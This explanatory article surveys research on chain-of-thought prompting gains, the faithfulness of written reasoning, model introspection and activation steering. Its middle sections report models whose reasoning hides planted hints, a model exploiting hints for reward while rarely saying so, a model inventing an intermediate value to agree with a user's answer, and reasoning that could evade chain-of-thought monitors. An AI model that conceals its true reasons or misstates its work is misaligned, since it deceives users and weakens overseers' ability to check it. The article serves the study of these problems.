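The current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so an evaluator has to ask for a direct answer or, where the developer allows it, write the start of one for the model to continue.

### Which tasks gain

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested whether chain-of-thought prompting helps with every kind of reasoning, as many researchers had assumed in its early years. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers published at three conferences in 2024. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

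They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and almost none on commonsense questions. The clearest evidence came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Up to 95% of the total gain came from items where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, but it predicted gains better than any feature they could find for the other questions.

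Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For mathematics problems, they had models write a Python program as the plan. Models got only a small part of the gain when they answered directly from the program, and did much better when they worked through it step by step. Running the program on a computer usually worked better still. Chain of thought seems to help most when a problem has many small steps to carry out and keep track of.

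These results don't seem to depend on the baseline. When Ariel and colleagues checked the claim on BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks under the requested baseline and 18.2 points more under the forced baseline.

More recent tests on small models agree. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured these gains in percentage points:

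| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

For the baseline, Kurtulush asked for a direct answer and cut replies off, after 32 tokens on most benchmarks. A model that started to reason could run out of tokens before reaching its answer, which would lower the baseline score. The cutoff probably had little effect on GSM8K. The two smaller models scored 23.1% and 13.8% on it, close to their 20% and 9% in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where direct answers were about one token long.

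The gain also grew with the number of steps in a problem. Without chain of thought, Qwen-2.5-32B correctly answered 54.2% of one-step GSM8K problems but 18.0% of those with four to six steps. With chain of thought, its accuracy stayed above 90%.

Chain of thought can also make answers worse. Across 25 tasks, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found average gains of 23 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 25 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but both models did worse at recommending films and at picking the funniest misspelling of a band or film name. Accuracy can fall on symbolic tasks too. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, found that turning on the reasoning mode lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes. It made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, which was already close to the maximum on several of the tasks.

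The largest recent comparison, *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), tested eight prompting techniques on ten datasets, all multiple-choice. On eight models that weren't already reasoning, five prompts that encouraged reasoning raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points, with no significant difference between the five. On questions like these, such prompts appear to add nothing when a model already reasons by itself. On four models with reasoning turned on, they changed accuracy by at most 0.51 points, and none of the changes was significant.

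### Wording and format

Changing the order of examples or the formatting of a prompt moved accuracy by tens of points in work by Yao Lu, Melanie Sclar, Moran Mizrahi and others that Preet and colleagues cite. But a gain is the difference between accuracy with and without chain-of-thought prompting, so some of these effects cancel out when both conditions use the same template. In the panel that Ariel and colleagues tested, 92–96% of pairs of models had the same order of gain under two random templates.

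The wording of the request for a direct answer matters more than the wording of "Let's think step by step." Changing the request reversed 13% of pairs on GSM8K under the requested baseline, but only 1% under the forced baseline. Changing "Let's think step by step" reversed about 2%. A researcher who can test only a few wordings should therefore start with the request for a direct answer.

The first Wharton report, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), shows that an average can hide large differences on individual questions. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, with some prompts beginning "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one opening, and on another it was right 63 points more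 often with the other. Averaged over all the questions, the difference nearly disappeared. Testing a polite prompt on only a handful of questions could therefore easily produce a large effect in either direction.

A later study in the series tested whether telling a model to act as an expert improves its accuracy. It found no consistent improvement across six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the study, told Penn Today that when language models first came out, people assumed such personas would help, but that "it matters less today".

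### Extracting the answer

A program normally finds the final answer in each reply and compares it with the correct one. Chain-of-thought replies are long and may mention several possible answers, so a mistake in this program can affect the scores for one prompting method much more than the other.

An early draft of Kurtulush's paper reported that chain of thought made models much worse on MMLU and ARC. The scoring program took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, so it always recorded "A" when a model went through the options in order before choosing one. Fixing this bug removed the apparent harm. A second bug made working code fail on HumanEval, so that Qwen-2.5-32B appeared to solve 15.9% of the problems directly when it really solved 62.2%. This error would have raised the measured gain from chain of thought from 23 points to about 70. The corrected paper may still include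 results from the faulty program, because the direct scores it gives for HumanEval problems of different depths average about 16%.

The rule for reading answers from replies can change the results, even in careful studies. Preet and colleagues found that reading the first answer in a reply instead of the last changed one technique's score by more than 30 points, and no other technique's by more than 0.2. Ariel and colleagues scored every reply twice, once accepting only answers in the required box and once accepting correct answers in any form. One of the larger Qwen models usually left out the box when asked for a direct answer, and its gain on GSM8K was 85.4 points under the strict rule but 56.8 under the lenient one. Five-shot prompting gained 21.72 points on BIG-Bench Hard under the strict rule but only 1.42 under the lenient one, because the examples had mostly taught the models to use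 the box.

### Repeated runs

Models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from the choice of tokens. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 100 times and used three standards for passing it: a correct answer every time, at least 90 times, or at least 51 times. GPT-4o's pass rate was about 18 percentage points higher under the loosest standard than under the strictest.

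The standard can also change whether a prompt seems to matter. Removing the instruction about answer format reduced the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini got right every time by 12 points, but it made no significant difference to the share it got right most of the time. The instruction had made the model more consistent without clearly increasing the number of questions it could usually answer. (The report also compares all three standards with a 25% chance of guessing right. That is misleading for the strictest one, because a model that guessed would almost never be right 100 times in a row.)

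A test with too few questions gives an imprecise estimate of the average gain, even if each question is run many times. In that report, the 95% intervals often extend about 5 points either side of the estimate despite 100 runs per question, because the test has only 198 questions. A single run on a few thousand questions can give a more precise estimate, though it doesn't measure how consistent the model is on each question.

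### Questions seen in training

Public benchmarks often end up in training data. If a model has memorised the final answer to a question, it can answer correctly without reasoning, so the measured gain from chain of thought is too small. If it has memorised a worked solution, the measured gain may be too large.

Kurtulush checked for memorisation with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps the same steps. Chain of thought raised accuracy on the changed problems by 65.4 points for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and by 59.8 for Qwen-2.5-32B, fairly close to the gains on the original problems. Memorising particular questions therefore can't explain most of the gain on school mathematics. For Qwen-2.5-32B, direct accuracy was 9.5 points lower on the changed problems, while accuracy with chain of thought was only 3.6 points lower. Some memorised answers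 could have caused the larger drop in direct accuracy, or the new numbers may have been harder to work with in one step.

Memorisation is harder to rule out on MMLU and ARC. The same three models answered 82–95% of the ARC questions correctly without reasoning, which leaves little room for chain of thought to help. But high baseline scores can't explain all the small gains on multiple-choice tests. In the *ReasonLab* comparison, models that weren't already reasoning averaged only 48% with a direct prompt, and reasoning prompts still added less than 5 points.

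### The cost in tokens

Chain of thought takes longer and costs more because the model writes many more tokens. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an average of 197 tokens per question with chain of thought and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote 245, compared with about one for a direct answer. Gains of 65 and 87 points on multi-step arithmetic easily justify the extra tokens, but those tokens are wasted on a task where accuracy falls.

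A direct answer also takes less computation than chain-of-thought prompting. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for example by combining direct answers to several different prompts. For calculations, having the model write a short program and then running it may work better than either method.

For models with built-in reasoning, the first reasoning tokens seem to matter more than later ones, though not always. Preet and colleagues found that turning on reasoning raised accuracy by 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the limit from 1,024 reasoning tokens to 8,192 then added 0.48 to 2.10 points of accuracy and 342 to 788 tokens per question across the four model families they tested. With the lower limit, Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored 68.11%, the same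 as with no reasoning.

### What a well-reported gain states

A report of gains from chain-of-thought prompting should state which model and reasoning setting the researchers used, the exact request, how they obtained the direct answer, and how often that answer ran long. It should also give the scoring rule, the number of questions, templates and runs, and the uncertainty.

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max answered 398 MATH-500 questions that have numeric answers, under eight prompt templates at temperature 0. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) over a prompt that asked for the answer alone, but 79% of the replies to that prompt ran past 16 tokens. The gain was 16.0 points (12.5 to 19.5) over an answer already started for the model and limited to 16 more tokens. The scoring program accepted only a number in the last complete answer box. Reporting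 the average number of tokens in each condition would let readers judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the tokens used.

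## Does written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A chain of thought can raise accuracy by 60 points and still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Readers who treat it as an explanation usually assume that the reasoning is plausible (it reads as a good argument for the answer), that the answer depends on it (a different chain could have led to a different answer), and that it names the factors that decided the answer. The third property is roughly what researchers mean by faithfulness.

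Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a quiz asks which planet has the shortest day, and the prompt adds that a professor thinks it is Saturn. The model picks Jupiter, the right answer, when it doesn't see that remark, and Saturn when it does. Before answering "Saturn", it might write any of these:

| What the model writes | Good argument? | Does the answer depend on it? | Names the professor's opinion? |
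|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent paragraph about how fast Saturn spins, after the remark has already settled the answer | Yes | No | No |
| "Big, has rings, so quick", a muddle that tips the model from Jupiter to Saturn | No | Yes | No |
| "The professor says Saturn", when the model would have picked Saturn without writing anything | No | No | Yes |

Anyone can judge plausibility by reading the chain, but testing the other two properties requires experiments, because the text looks the same whether or not the model used it to reach its answer.

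### Planting a hint

Hint tests check whether the reasoning names a factor that the researcher knows about, having put it there. They usually go like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion or a line of fake metadata containing the "answer".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
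4. Count how many of those chains mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this design well known in 2023. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the planted cues systematically changed models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, but the written reasoning did not mention them. If models reached their answers only through the written reasoning, a cue that left no trace there could not change the answer. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* disputes the wider conclusions but accepts that the experiment roughly rules out this simple account.

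Even reasoning models, which might be expected to do better because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, often don't mention hints that change their answers. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

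Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. None of the 12 is among today's leading commercial models, so these figures provide little evidence about how the leading models behave.

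How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Across the models Young tested, acknowledgment was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for hints that gave someone's opinion (53.9%). Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single "faithfulness rate" for a model therefore depends mostly on which hints were used to test it.

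A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint and then suppress any mention of it in the reply. A more ordinary explanation is that final replies are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the final reply learns much less about the hint than someone who can read the trace.

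All these percentages are less reliable than they look, partly because deciding whether a chain of thought "acknowledges" a hint takes judgment. Young reports that three automatic scoring methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. That difference is too small to explain the gap between 39.7% and 89.9%, but it could easily change the ranking of models with similar rates.

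The other problem is that a model may switch answers by chance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the 198 GPQA questions with no hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, a hint test would have counted those 16 switches as hint use, and as unfaithful if the chain didn't mention the hint. Anthropic's later work corrects for random guessing, but METR points out that the correction fails when a model has already ruled out an option or two.

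### Changing the reasoning to see if the answer changes

To find out whether an answer depends on the reasoning, researchers change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with an Anthropic assistant model of 175 billion weights. They collected 100 chains for each question on eight multiple-choice tasks, with about four sentences per chain, and then interfered in four ways:

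- They cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer at once.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.
- They had a model that couldn't see the question reword the chain.

In one example, the answer clearly depended on the written steps. The question described a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

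On other tasks, cutting the written reasoning short or inserting a mistake mostly didn't change the answer. The table gives the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake.

| Task | Changed when cut short | Changed after a mistake | Gain from chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 44% | 52% | 15.3 |
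| LogiQA (logic questions) | 26% | 31% | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 12% | 21% | 3.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 0.8 |

Removing the whole chain of reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on three science tasks, including ARC-Easy. Since the model would have given most of the same science answers without the reasoning, the reasoning could have been a justification for an answer already settled. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, presumably because it introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected, so a gain in accuracy is a bad measure of how much the answers depend on the reasoning.

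Rewording the chains of thought made almost no difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that their phrasing carried hidden information useful to the model. Filler dots did not improve accuracy, but newer models do gain from filler tokens, so that result may no longer hold.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers depended less on the reasoning when the model was larger or the sums were easier. The measure can't show that reasoning becomes less faithful as models improve, because a model that can answer correctly without reasoning has no need to change its answer afterward. The title of a later check of the result, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suggests that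 low dependence may partly reflect high accuracy.

### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

A chain of thought might leave out the hint and still be part of how the hint changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many layers and tokens, so any short text about it must omit some of it.

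They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models (two from the Llama family and one Gemma) failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they followed it. They then measured how much of the hint's influence went through the chain. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option. Then

direct effect = p(question with hint, original chain) − p(question without hint, original chain)

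indirect effect = p(question without hint, hinted chain) − p(question without hint, original chain)

The model writes the original chain before it sees the hint, and the hinted chain after it sees the hint but without mentioning it. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the hinted chain. If the probability of the hinted answer still rises, the chain itself must be raising it. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the probability rose for all three models on all three datasets, so these chains influenced the answer and were not just added afterwards. The results were less consistent for reasoning models. With a metadata hint, the indirect effect for Qwen-3-32B was negative, meaning its chains made the hinted answer less likely.

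This is good evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. If a professor's remark leads the model to argue for Saturn, and the reasoning never mentions the professor, it misleads the reader about why the model chose Saturn, even if every sentence in it helped produce the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 Gemma chains mentioned it was close to 90%, and they take this as a sign that the model had merely left the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and most users read one chain. For metadata and visual hints, sampling more chains barely raised this chance for the small models. When the automatic judge reported that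 a chain mentioned the hint, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The findings from the dependence tests held when the researchers reran them on chains that contained no words from the hint.

### Comparing the explanation with the computation

Hint tests and dependence tests examine only the text that goes into and comes out of the model. A more direct check is to trace the model's computation and compare it with the model's own description. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out the steps.

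The tracing showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum's approximate size. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

The explanation gives a plausible and correct way to add, but the model used a different one. The two can differ because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but developed its own way of adding during training, and nothing in that training required them to match. The explanation also came after the answer, so this case tests the model's account of itself, not a chain of thought that it could have used to reach the answer.

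In another case from the same work, Haiku wrote its reasoning before its answer. The user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4. Haiku couldn't work out the cosine, but it wrote down 0.8 as if it had. The tracing showed that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. The final answer may well have depended on the written 0.8, but the written reasoning didn't show where that number came from. These few cases, all from one model, show that such mismatches happen but not how often.

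### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The strongest reply to this evidence concerns difficult tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) bases its case for reading models' reasoning on the fact that a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing anything down. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down some of the information it relies on. Current models mostly do this in ordinary language because they learned from it.

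Most hint tests use hints that a model can follow with little need for a chain of thought, such as "the answer is A". METR measured this by showing models a hint and asking them to state immediately which answer it pointed to. All three hint types that METR copied from Anthropic were trivial by this test, meaning that the models could identify the answer with at least 99% confidence without written reasoning.

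METR therefore made the hints harder. It wrote 131 hints, some of which required the model to count the letters in a string or solve a small puzzle to find the answer. It replaced multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B.

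The results depend on what counts as faithful. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model misstates where the sum came from but shows the whole calculation. Under a strict standard, which requires the model to mention the hint, models were not reliably faithful even with hard hints. METR also used a relaxed standard, which the reasoning meets if it mentions the hint or shows every major step in solving it. Among 21,272 runs with hints that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, only three plausibly failed the relaxed standard. METR adds that Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions in parallel with different models.

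A chain of thought can also reveal that a model used a hint, even when the chain doesn't mention it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and chain, but not the prompt, and had it judge whether the model had used a hint. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those where it had not. It still caught about 99% when the hints were trivial, though chains often failed to mention those hints.

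These numbers probably overstate how well monitoring would work in the real world. METR's prompts pushed the models hard to use the hints, because the models often ignored them otherwise. The runs with hints used problems the model couldn't solve, while the honest runs used problems it could, and that difference alone may have made detection easier.

The argument shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that all of it is, and hint experiments can't close that gap. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* concedes that a chain could contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones stay hidden. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that monitoring will work just because a task requires writing out the reasoning. Fewer tasks also require written reasoning as models do more within a single pass and use filler tokens. For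 a hard calculation, a reader has good grounds to think that the written steps produced the answer. But the reasoning behind the choice to do that calculation is much shorter and may never be written down.

### Asking a model about a concept planted inside it

If models could observe their own internal states, their explanations might deserve more trust. To test whether they can, a researcher needs to know what the internal state contains, and the simplest way is to add something known to it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations of Claude models. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

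A response counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from what it had already written. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they weren't simply making it agreeable.

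In another experiment, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" at an earlier point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its internal state, and changing that state could make the account false.

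*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later tested open models and found that the ability to detect injections depends on training. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one. The instruction-tuned version gave no false alarms but missed most injections, partly because it had apparently been trained to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, it detected far more injections.

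In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier part of the conversation, and removed it before asking the model about the injection. When asked without further explanation, the model almost always denied that a concept had been injected. It denied this much less often when given a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states.

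| Model and condition | Says yes with an injection | Says yes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, also naming the concept | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, base | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B, instruction-tuned | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

On Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It would be hard to rely on self-reports that depend this much on a page of background reading.

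Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what it means when a model correctly reports an injection (*Can LLMs Introspect?*). In Lindsey's main test, the trials with altered activations were also the only trials with anything odd about them, so a model that detects only oddness would score just as well. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could choose only between an injection and no interference, they reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When they were given a third option for interference through the text, neither model could reliably tell text interference from injections.

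Claude might do better. In a different test, by Lindsey, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly and also report an unrelated word that Lindsey injected while they read it, which suggests some ability to distinguish the injected word from the text. Singh and colleagues could not run their own test on Claude because outsiders can't inject anything into it.

They also object that even a model with better scores might not be introspecting. A simple alarm could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in the residual stream grew too large. Its report would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but few people would call that introspection. Lindsey's own definition requires the model to represent the fact that it has a certain thought, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't show this directly.

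*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that many features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance and switch off later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". The model names the concept using largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This mechanism is more complex than a single threshold, but a detector for unusual activity could be built in much the same way.

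## How are a model's internal states changed directly?

To inject the concept "dust" into a model, as Lindsey did, a researcher first needs a vector that represents dust in that model. Most methods for finding one rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, and that assumption is only partly true.

### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman". If a concept has a direction v, adding a multiple of v to an activation should strengthen the concept without changing anything perpendicular to v.

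An activation with a few thousand entries has only a few thousand perpendicular directions, but a model represents far more concepts than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) adopts the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which says that models use directions that are almost perpendicular. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of these. The drawback for steering is that pushing an activation along one direction also moves it slightly along many others.

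The strong form of the linear hypothesis says that a network represents every concept it uses linearly. This is false, because some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak form says this of only some concepts, which makes it almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one concept, one model, one layer and one set of texts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

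Results can depend on how researchers define the concept they look for in a model's activations. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but from the point of view of the player about to move.

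### Building a steering vector

The most common recipe is the difference in means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used it on Llama 2 7B Chat, for behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later:

1. Write pairs of contrasting texts. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. In one copy the text ends with the letter for the immediate reward, and in the other with the letter for the delayed one.
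2. Run the model on both copies and record one activation from each. Braun took it at the answer letter, after layer 13 of 32, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. Do this for 250 questions, and average the two groups of activations separately.
4. Subtract the average for the delayed rewards from the average for the immediate ones. The result is the steering vector.
5. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it at the same layer while the model answers new questions.

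The dollars and the week appear in both copies, so they mostly cancel in the subtraction. The letters cancel only if the immediate reward is A in some pairs and B in others. Otherwise the vector would partly encode a preference for one letter.

Suppose activations had just two entries. If the average with the property is (3, 1) and the average without it is (1, 1), then

v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

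A new text produces the activation h = (1, 2), and the researcher picks a strength of α = 1.5. The steered activation is

h' = (1, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (4, 2)

Suppose the rest of the model computes a score for the property by multiplying the entries by the weights 1 and −0.5 and adding the results. The score is 1 − 1 = 0 before steering and 4 − 1 = 3 afterwards. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns these scores into probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95 that the model shows the property.

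If the weights had been 0 and 1 instead, the same push would have changed nothing, even though the first entry would still separate the two groups of texts perfectly. A direction can therefore distinguish texts without being one the model uses to write them.

### Other ways to find a direction

The main methods differ mostly in what a researcher has to supply.

| Method | Material needed | What has to be trained |
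|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts | Nothing |
| Difference in means | Usually hundreds of contrasting texts | Nothing |
| Persona vector | A description of a trait, plus a second model to write prompts and judge replies | Nothing |
| Inference-time intervention | Dozens of labelled examples | Linear probes |
| ReFT-r1 | Example replies that contain the concept | One direction |
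| Sparse-autoencoder steering | A very large collection of activations | The autoencoder |

Activation addition, the "Love" minus "Hate" method of Turner and colleagues, pads the two prompts to the same number of tokens, subtracts their activations position by position, and adds the result to the activations at the first tokens of the user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful". A vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank space, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's texts that were about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. But the vector comes from only one pair of prompts, so it also includes any other differences between them.

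Kenneth Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention to make a model's answers more truthful. They trained linear probes on the attention heads, then steered only the heads whose probes best distinguished true statements from false ones.

A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, computed almost automatically. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) describes it clearly. Given a description of the trait, a strong model writes instructions to show it, instructions to avoid it, and neutral questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge model discards replies that didn't follow their instruction, and the researchers average the activations over every token of the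 remaining replies. Adding the vector with a negative strength suppresses the trait. Developers can also use these vectors to monitor a model's character without changing it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* links one such direction in several open-weight models to the helpful, professional character that chatbots normally play.

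ReFT-r1 learns a direction by keeping the model's own weights fixed and training a single vector until the steered model writes replies containing the concept. It is a rank-one intervention because every change it makes lies along that one direction. It did well on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which a judge model rates each steered reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one of them makes the final score zero. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports scores at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B of 0.630 for ReFT-r1, 0.322 for difference in means and 0.191 for sparse autoencoders.

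### Sparse autoencoders and Golden Gate Claude

With all the methods above, the researcher has to decide on a concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of directions, and people work out afterwards what they mean. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current token. The vector b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the sum and total activity, so most of the f's are zero for any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

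To steer, they clamped a feature, which means holding its activity at a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the procedure. The software computes the sum and notes how far it falls short of the real activation. It then replaces f with c, recomputes the sum and adds the shortfall back. Everything else cancels, leaving

h' = h + (c − f)d

Clamping is therefore ordinary vector addition, except that the strength adjusts itself at each token according to how active the feature already was.

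One of the 34 million features was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours in May 2024. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

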